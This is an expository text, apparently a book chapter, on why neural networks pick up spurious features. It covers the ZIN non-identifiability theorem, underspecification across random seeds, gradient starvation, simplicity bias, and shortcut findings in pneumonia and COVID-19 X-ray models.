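In 1988, Pavel, Gluck and Henkle at Stanford directly compared how people and networks generalise, in *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*. Volunteers diagnosed imaginary patients who had some combination of four symptoms and one of two diseases. They trained on eight of the 16 possible patients and were told the correct answer after each diagnosis. Training stopped when a volunteer got 32 answers in a row right or had seen each of these patients 32 times. Of the 78 volunteers, 39 learned the task. Everyone then diagnosed all 16 patients, including the eight new ones.

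Many rules fit the training patients. Under one, an XOR rule on the last two symptoms, the disease is A if both are present or both are absent, and B otherwise. Another rule uses only the first three symptoms, which works because each of their eight combinations occurs exactly once in training. The two rules give the same diagnosis for every training patient, but they give different diagnoses for every new patient because each new patient is a training patient with the fourth symptom changed. In the table, 1 means a symptom is present and 0 means it is absent.

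| Training patient | Disease | New patient | Rule on symptoms 3 and 4 | Rule on symptoms 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 1110 | B | A |
| 1100 | A | 1101 | B | A |
| 0111 | A | 0110 | B | A |
| 1000 | A | 1001 | B | A |
| 0010 | B | 0011 | A | B |
| 0001 | B | 0000 | A | B |
| 1010 | B | 1011 | A | B |
| 0101 | B | 0100 | A | B |

Mitchell counts 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the new patients, all of which fit the training set. Of the 39 successful volunteers, 15 gave answers that matched the XOR rule, and the rest found other solutions. This is a problem for Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who relied on a shared human sense of what is reasonable. People may have such a sense about woods and tanks, but the volunteers did not agree about meaningless symptoms, where background knowledge could not help them.

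Pavel and colleagues computed every solution available to the smallest network that could do the task, rather than training networks for the comparison. This network has two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Its 18 solutions labelled the new patients in only eight of the 256 possible ways, so restricting the size of the network is a strong bias. But it was not the bias people had, since only three of the eight matched the answers of any volunteer, about as many as one would expect by chance if the two sets were unrelated. Somewhat larger networks could reproduce the human answers, but the number of solutions rises rapidly as hidden units are added.

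The volunteers' first guesses seemed to matter. Those who did not end up with the XOR rule had often found, within a few trials, a rule that worked for all but one or two patients. Pavel and colleagues tried to give networks a comparable starting point. They trained a network to reproduce one volunteer's final answers to all 16 patients, then retrained it on the same person's early answers, and finally trained it on the eight training patients alone. In their preliminary results, the network often returned to that person's solution. Starting values can evidently carry information that the training set lacks. But here that information came from the volunteer's answers to the new patients, which a designer would want the network to work out itself.

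### Two processes that produce the same data

The training data in all of these examples has gaps. No photograph has a yellow pixel, and half the patients never appear. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that even unlimited examples of every combination would not solve the problem, at least if the designers want a model that keeps working when a correlation changes.

Some researchers call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label, because its relation to the label stays the same in every environment. A spurious feature's relation to the label varies between environments. The learner receives examples from several environments mixed together, with no record of which environment each came from.

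Their example uses images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 in red or green. Shape, colour and label each take the value 0 or 1, and there are two environments of equal size. In the "shape process", the shape is invariant:

- A coin toss picks the shape.
- The label equals the shape with probability 0.75.
- The colour equals the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.

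In the "colour process", the two features swap roles:

- A coin toss picks the colour.
- The label equals the colour with probability 0.85.
- The shape equals the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the frequency of each combination. For instance, in environment 1 of the shape process, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of examples.

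| Features that match the label | Shape process, env. 1 | Shape process, env. 2 | Colour process, env. 1 | Colour process, env. 2 | Either process, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The four columns for single environments all differ, but averaging the two columns for either process gives the last column. Every combination occurs, and a million more examples would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages. A learner that receives the pooled data cannot tell which process produced them, so it will behave the same way in both cases, even though relying on the shape is right in only one.

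Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested models in a new environment, where the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. They compared ordinary training with two methods meant to avoid spurious features without using environment labels. Learning from failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong, and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) infers how to divide the data into environments. They also tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires the true environment labels. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

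| Method | Knows the environments | Shape process | Colour process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The shape process is a standard benchmark, and anyone who ran only that benchmark would conclude that EIIL had solved the problem. On the colour process, EIIL does far worse than guessing because it still relies on the shape.

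The theorem extends this to every pooled distribution of this kind. Write V for the invariant feature, S for the spurious one and Y for the label. The rules of probability allow the same joint distribution to be split up in two ways:

P(V, S, Y) = P(V) × P(Y | V) × P(S | Y, V)

P(V, S, Y) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | Y, S)

The first line describes a process that draws V, then a label that depends on V, and then S. The second line, read the same way, describes a rival process that draws S with its frequency in the data, then a label with the frequency that labels have given that value of S, and finally V given both. Each draw needs only a random number and a table of frequencies, so the rival is a process that could actually be run, in which S causes the label and V is a by-product. It generates exactly the same data. If there are several invariant features, swapping one of them is enough to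 construct a rival.

Anyone who knows about birds will still reject as implausible the process in which the forest determines the species, but that judgment relies on knowledge that the pooled photographs do not contain. The theorem also assumes that the learner gets only inputs and labels. IRM could do well on both datasets because it was given one more fact about each example, and Lin and colleagues show that a record such as the time or place can sometimes stand in for that fact. They suggest that other methods succeed because of assumptions that usually go unstated, such as the assumption that an ordinarily trained model relies mainly on the spurious feature.

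### Equal on the test, unequal elsewhere

Even when several rules fit the training data, real networks might have biases strong enough to lead them to much the same rule every time. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of model many times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial values and the order of the examples. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently on other data.

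In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so choosing between them by test score would have been pointless. On pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

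The other main experiment used BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks by training it further. A hundred adapted copies scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on held-out sentence pairs in natural language inference. Their scores differed much more on stress tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BERT on rating how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely a model's ratings followed the association between occupations and gender. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed. The researchers found the same pattern in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

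D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which doing well on the training distribution itself pushes every model towards the unwanted feature. The results on pixelated images show both problems. Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, and the differences between seeds were small compared with that loss. Retraining with new seeds and picking the best network would therefore recover only a small part of it.

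*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines why networks trained with different seeds can differ by more than one point on an ordinary test set, even after long training. It splits the test set in half and checks whether networks that do better on one half also do better on the other. It concludes that the differences are almost entirely noise from the limited number of test images. This fits what D'Amour and colleagues found. The networks are about equally good on data like the training data, so an ordinary test, however large, cannot identify which one will do better on other kinds of data.

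The random seed can sometimes determine whether a network learns the intended rule. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks, starting from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, to judge whether the objects in an image were the same or different. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five seeds did well on three new kinds of image, but one or two did much worse. The pretrained weights were identical, so only the order of the training examples could have caused the difference. Five seeds is a small sample, but the weaker seeds did much worse on all three kinds of image.

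*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shifts, found much less of this variation. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on data from new sources and 2.0 on data from familiar ones. *WILDS* suggests this may be because its datasets include several training environments and a validation set from outside them. That would agree with Lin and colleagues' theorem, since the environments and the validation set both supply information that a single pooled dataset lacks. However, the comparison was not controlled, and the networks may have agreed for other reasons.

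Language models are affected too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), rerunning the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds moved the benchmark score by about twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected from 1,000 questions. Some differences that had looked like effects of the recipe were therefore too small to interpret. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) corrects for variation between seeds in medical imaging, where it raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

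None of these scores shows which features the models use. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore separately measures how many near-optimal models a training procedure finds, how much their predictions differ, and how much the input features they rely on differ.

### Who has to supply the rest

A learner needs something besides inputs and labels to choose between features, such as a record of the environments, a fact about the subject, or a built-in preference for some rules over others. Without any of these, the choice is arbitrary. Designers don't necessarily have to state the relevant features for each new task, because one bias can serve many tasks. For example, a preference for rules with few features handles the red pixel, and would handle a stray pixel elsewhere in another dataset equally well.

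Mitchell did not think people had to set the bias by hand. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) proposed a framework in which a program extends its language for describing concepts when that language is inadequate. Gordon and desJardins treat the choice of a bias as a search that a system can carry out itself.

But a search needs a standard for comparing biases, and the same problem arises in choosing that standard. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data will not usefully separate D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, and it cannot favour the shape in one of Lin and colleagues' datasets and the colour in the other. The standard has to use other information, such as accuracy at a hospital that contributed no training data. Someone still has to choose the standard, but the same one can be used for many diseases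 and kinds of scan.

There is also a limit on how general a bias can be. The two datasets of digits look identical once pooled but require opposite choices of feature, so any fixed method that sees only the pooled examples must fail on at least one of them. A general method can replace the designers' judgment only on tasks where it favors the features they want. D'Amour and colleagues ask whether the extra constraints have to be specific to each application. No impossibility theorem can answer this, because the answer depends on which features designers tend to want in practice and which features networks tend to favor.

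## Why training prefers some features to others

The random seed affects what a network learns, but some outcomes recur across seeds. Image classifiers often rely more on backgrounds than on objects, and more on texture than on shape. Sometimes the spurious feature predicts the label better than the intended one, as colour does in Lin and colleagues' shape process. A model then cannot reach the lowest average loss without using the spurious feature.

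Waterbirds needs a different explanation, because a bird's appearance determines its label and a model that recognised every bird would gain nothing from the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, noticed that most theories of shortcuts assumed a core feature that was either unreliable or hard to compute. They asked why models still learn shortcuts when the core feature is reliable and easy to compute. Much of the answer lies in how training reduces the loss step by step.

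### A worked example

Networks train by gradient descent. Each step calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight (an adjustable number) increased slightly. It then changes each weight in proportion to that weight's rate, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Consider a model with two weights, both starting at zero, and labels of +1 or −1. The core feature has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature has size 3, perhaps because the background fills more of the picture than the bird, and its sign matches the label in 95 per cent of examples. The model predicts the sign of its score:

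score = (core weight × core feature) + (spurious weight × spurious feature)

Let m be the score multiplied by the label, so that m is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss, which is the two-label version of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Each example then contributes the following amount to a weight's gradient:

label × feature × 1 / (1 + e^m)

The fraction measures how much error remains on that example. It is 0.5 at the start, approaches 0 as the model becomes confidently right, and approaches 1 as it becomes confidently wrong. The first gradients are therefore:

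core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

spurious: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

At first, the spurious weight grows 2.7 times as fast as the core weight because the spurious feature is larger, even though it is less reliable. If the spurious feature also had size 1, its first gradient would be 0.45, slightly below the core feature's. The table shows how the weights change when each step adds the full gradient.

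| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | m, ordinary examples | m, exceptions | Core gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 3.64 | −2.14 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 0.069 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 0.047 |

After one step, the model classifies about 95 per cent of the examples correctly and with high confidence, so they now contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The gradient for the core weight has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value, and most of what remains comes from the exceptions. The model needs 23 steps to classify the exceptions correctly. Without the spurious feature, the core weight would have passed 1.87 in seven steps.

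The spurious weight settles near 0.49 instead of returning to zero, because at that value the ordinary examples and the exceptions push it equally hard in opposite directions. The core weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

### Gradient starvation

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because once a network has learned one feature, too little gradient remains for it to learn others. They brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, leaving the whiskers and outlines of the animals in the pictures, and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The network classified new photographs altered in the same way perfectly, but scored only 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

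They also proved a bound for a simplified network. Suppose every training example of a class has feature A, and one in ten also has feature B, which never occurs in the other class. If training stops when the network is 99.99 per cent confident about examples with A alone, its confidence about an example with B alone is at most 72 per cent. B is conclusive evidence of the class, but the training examples that contain it also contain A, so the network can classify them without using B.

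In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if increasing the first one's strength in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two sets of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the sets, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not bring back the curve.

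Pezeshki and colleagues ran a stronger test by intervening on the mechanism. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which in their theory lets a network learn each feature independently of the others. They then trained a network to classify hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6. This is good evidence that gradient starvation contributes to the problem, although some of the gain may come from the four settings they tuned for the task.

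How much gradient is left depends on the strength of the correlation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, analysed a network in which one part has made the best possible use of the spurious feature before the rest has learned anything. If the feature is right in a share p of the examples, that part predicts with confidence p. The remaining error is 1 − p on the ordinary examples and p on the exceptions, so the core gradient is proportional to

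p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

It was proportional to 1/2 at the start, so it is now 4p(1 − p) times its original size. For a correlation of 95 per cent this factor is 0.19, which would reduce the 0.5 in the worked example to 0.095. (The figure in the table is lower because the first step there overshoots.) For 99 per cent the factor is about 0.04, and for a perfect correlation it is zero.

Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position, making the arrow a perfectly predictive feature. A network trained on the book could learn chess or learn to follow the arrows. In their view, the problem is that once the network follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it needs to do so. They see no harm in learning the arrows itself.

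### Margins and the long run

In the worked example, training eventually favors the core feature. When some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the highest possible m on its hardest example for a given overall size of the weights. Here, that classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, because any other weight would lower m for either the exceptions or the ordinary examples.

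Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why this is little comfort. They call the first statistical skew: because the spurious feature agrees with the label more often than not, training picks it up early and takes extremely long to lose it. For a version of the example in which both features have size 1, they solved the course of training exactly, using a similar loss, e^(−m). After training time t, with a correlation of p:

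core weight + spurious weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

core weight − spurious weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

When p is 0.95, the spurious weight is 37 per cent of the core weight at t = 100, 18 per cent at t = 10,000 and still 11 per cent at t = 1,000,000. The model classifies every training example correctly. Its reliance on the spurious feature causes errors only if that feature later takes larger values than it did in training, for example when a background is more vivid than any in the training set.

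An experiment tested whether networks behave in the same way. Its training set contained every image twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and once with the feature disagreeing. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same and only the frequencies change. Networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects. The max-margin classifier alone therefore does not explain what real networks learn.

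The second reason, geometric skew, is that the max-margin classifier can itself use the spurious feature. Suppose the hardest ordinary example has a core value of 1 and a spurious value of 2, and the hardest exception has a core value of 4 and a spurious value of −2 (all multiplied by the label). A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give both examples an m of at least 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.3 also achieve this:

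ordinary example: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1

exception: 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1

The overall size of these weights is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, half that of the core-only solution, so the max-margin classifier uses both features. On a later exception with a core value of 1, m is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the classifier is wrong, even though the core feature alone would have given the right answer.

This depends on the exceptions in the training set being easier than the ordinary examples. They usually are, because there are fewer of them, and a small sample of birds contains fewer odd poses and half-hidden heads than a large one. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on digits and CIFAR-10 that separating the classes requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, though they did not explain why. They also added a line to the CIFAR-10 images whose colour matched the class only during training. A ResNet's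 accuracy fell by about ten points or more when the colour no longer matched, which they attribute to the same geometry.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-weight model has to use the core feature to get its exceptions right, but a large network can memorise them from incidental details of each image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied the effect of growing models past the size needed to fit every training example. They reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, which ought to discourage shortcuts. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent. Networks wide enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group errors above 60 per cent, despite better average accuracy.

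The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds with a simpler classifier, whose worst-group error rose from 26.6 per cent at the best size to at least 42.4 per cent once it was large enough to fit all the training data. Without the reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so using a small model is no safeguard under ordinary training.

Reweighting affects a small model because the model cannot fit every example and has to accept more error on one group to reduce error on another. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, so multiplying some of the losses by a bigger number makes little difference. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and theory for linear models suggests that training reaches the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an example requires larger weights, so this solution tends to be the one that memorises the fewest examples.

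In Waterbirds, a model that classifies by background must memorise the 240 training images that break the rule. A rule based on the bird that misclassified 6 per cent of the training images would leave about 288, so the model would have less to memorise if it used the background. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. The memorisation required grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses a noisy core feature. When exceptions are rare enough, the large model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a small reweighted model's can be below a quarter.

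The proof assumes that the core feature is noisy, so it does not cover the case Nagarajan and colleagues studied, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In practice the two cases may differ little, because a network's estimate of a bird's species from a blurred photograph is noisy even though the species determines the label exactly.

Simulations support the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse. The same happened when they made the spurious feature much noisier than the core feature.

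### Simple and available features

In the worked example, "size" represented whatever makes a feature easy to use. Many researchers trying to identify this property in real networks start from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are simple to compute even when more complex ones predict better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. A feature needs one piece if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands. The paper proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with a one-piece feature and a three-band feature, it relies almost entirely on the one-piece feature. The weights on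 the other feature hardly move from their starting values.

They then tested standard image networks on images that each stacked a handwritten digit and a vehicle, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four architectures reached 100 per cent accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles among the images, so that they no longer matched the labels, did not change the outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Yet one of these architectures could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

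In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature always did. Small networks still used only the simple feature. They scored above 98 per cent on the training data but about 95 per cent on new data, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples for which the simple feature was wrong. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100 per cent on new data.

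*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations of simplicity bias rely on partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general definition of a feature. The paper rigorously defines the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Features can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They raised availability by making a feature larger and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations. To measure bias, they compared a trained model's reliance on each feature with that of the statistically optimal classifier. This comparison matters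 because using a correlated feature is sometimes correct.

Their networks relied too much on the more available feature, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. For very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, the researchers derived an approximate rule that sensitivity to a feature depends on its size multiplied by how far apart it places the two classes. The first gradients in the worked example follow a similar product, 3 × 0.9 against 1 × 1.

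They also tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape serving as a feature. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. On images from Waterbirds, as the background became more predictive, accuracy for birds on the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised that accuracy. Networks may therefore rely on the background partly because it covers so many pixels.

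Qiu and colleagues varied complexity more finely, using features computed from strings of bits. A parity feature depends on whether the number of −1s among certain bits is odd or even, and it gets much harder to learn as the number of bits grows. In one set-up, the spurious feature used four bits and the core feature used ten. Models took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one noticeably delayed learning of the core feature.

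Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, describe how an early advantage might perpetuate itself. Their neural feature ansatz (a proposed formula) is that, in each layer of a trained network,

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the training examples

where W is the layer's table of weights and ∇f lists how much the output changes when each of the layer's inputs changes slightly. In words, a layer gives more weight to whatever affects the output most. A feature that already affects the output strongly then gains weight and affects it more.

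They proved the formula only in special cases, but in networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between its two sides was above 0.85. They also used it to find a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the data. A network that detected lipstick in CelebA portraits with 90.8 per cent accuracy lost only 3.7 percentage points when they replaced everyone's lips with the same person's, but 27.2 when they did this to the region around the eyes. The formula covers only fully connected networks, and it describes which features a network relies on better than it explains why training favoured them.

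### Where the explanations disagree

All of these explanations imply that which features a network uses depends on more than how well they predict, and most imply that a stronger spurious correlation makes the problem worse. They differ on whether a network ever learns the core feature. Shah and colleagues found networks that ignored the complex features completely, even when the simple one was wrong 5 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues found that a network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation of 99 per cent. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step, so the network could not memorise the exceptions to the correlation, and these kept supplying gradient. With a fixed training set, a network can memorise the exceptions, and then that gradient disappears. Even so, later work found that networks often learn core features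 in ordinary training but do not use them well.

The order of learning is also in dispute. Under starvation, a network should learn the spurious feature first and the core feature later, if at all. Qiu and colleagues saw this order with parity features, but with staircase features, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, the network learned both features at the same time. They think staircase features resemble real data more closely. The order matters in practice because several remedies find the examples that break the spurious correlation by looking at what a network gets wrong early in training.

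The findings conflict most sharply on linear models. Hermann and colleagues found these models nearly unbiased and attribute the bias to nonlinearity, whereas both skews described by Nagarajan and colleagues occur in linear models. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes, for which the loss has a single best solution that a linear model can reach whatever the features' sizes. When the classes are perfectly separable, as in the worked example, the weights grow without limit and the result depends on when training stops.

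Availability and predictivity may not be fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses networks through the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks, and measures how available a label is to a model. Availability rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation, so the two are not independent on this measure. In Waterbirds, most of the birds are landbirds, and this imbalance acted as a further shortcut. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

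Researchers have tested most of these mechanisms on real image networks, but usually with features they planted themselves. These experiments show that each mechanism can operate, but not how much it contributes to a typical failure. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible even in the easiest tasks.

### When the preference helps

A network needs some preference among features, and preferring strong, simple ones often works well. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation may partly explain why deep networks generalise at all, because it keeps them from learning the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues also expect it to protect against overfitting when training and test data have the same dominant features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reducing reliance on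 a spurious feature and reducing test loss, which implies that using the feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

Simplicity bias doesn't always help, even on data from the training distribution. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a noisy simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy on such data by about five points. But the usual complaint about simplicity bias concerns data from other distributions, where whether it does harm depends on which feature the designers wanted the model to use.

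In two experiments with nearly identical data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of photographs of planes and trucks and coloured it according to the class. They present the network's reliance on the star in the first experiment as an example of a spurious feature. In the second, they trained on only 553 photographs and kept the star in the test images. The network fitted its training data early, when its test accuracy was about 80 per cent. Its test accuracy then rose to 99.4 per cent as it learned the star.

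## Finding out which features a trained model uses

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had added the star themselves, so they could check whether their network used it. Designers who train on an ordinary dataset start with only a good test score, and they cannot tell which features a network uses by looking at its millions of weights. They have to change the model's inputs and see how the output changes, or calculate which parts of an input affected the output.

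### Testing on data from another source

A test on data from a new source can expose a shortcut that an ordinary test set misses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran such tests with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

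A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or the NIH alone (0.733). The combined score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's, so knowing which hospital an image came from helps to predict its label.

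The AUC of a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone, without using anything in the X-rays, can be calculated from all possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In 73 per cent of pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 25 per cent, both come from the same hospital, so the rule can only rank them at random and is right half the time on average. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

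They then varied the correlation directly, using five training cohorts. Each cohort had equal numbers of examples from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
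| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.1. Still, every network trained on an unbalanced cohort did better than the one trained on the balanced cohort at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana.

The drop in Indiana does not show which feature the network used. To study how an image could reveal its hospital, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The evidence about the metal token comes from this second network. It shows only that the token was available as a clue, although Bell and Wang describe the token as something the pneumonia network learned. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH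 image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty, so masking the token would probably not have hidden the hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case, in which several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. These groups typically took negative images from one source and positive images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this set-up with negative images from the NIH and 408 positive images from journal figures and websites. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, the AUC fell from 0.995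 to 0.70 on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

A model can also do worse on data from elsewhere without relying on spurious features. Journals may print unusually clear cases, for example, while the Spanish images were labeled using laboratory tests, so some positive images looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the performance gap remained. Using simpler networks did not close the gap either.

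To look for the features responsible, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, also called saliency maps. The maps often highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between images. In one example, putting a marker from a negative image onto a positive one divided the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by nearly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

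Good performance at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because the correlation may hold there too. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could detect a patient's sex in both datasets, so a difference in infection rates between men and women could raise the external score without any evidence from the lungs. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example, the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network might learn to detect the tube, pass tests at many hospitals, and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis.

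Testers need a second dataset for an external test, but they don't need to suspect any particular feature. They must still judge whether the new source is different enough to break the correlations that matter.

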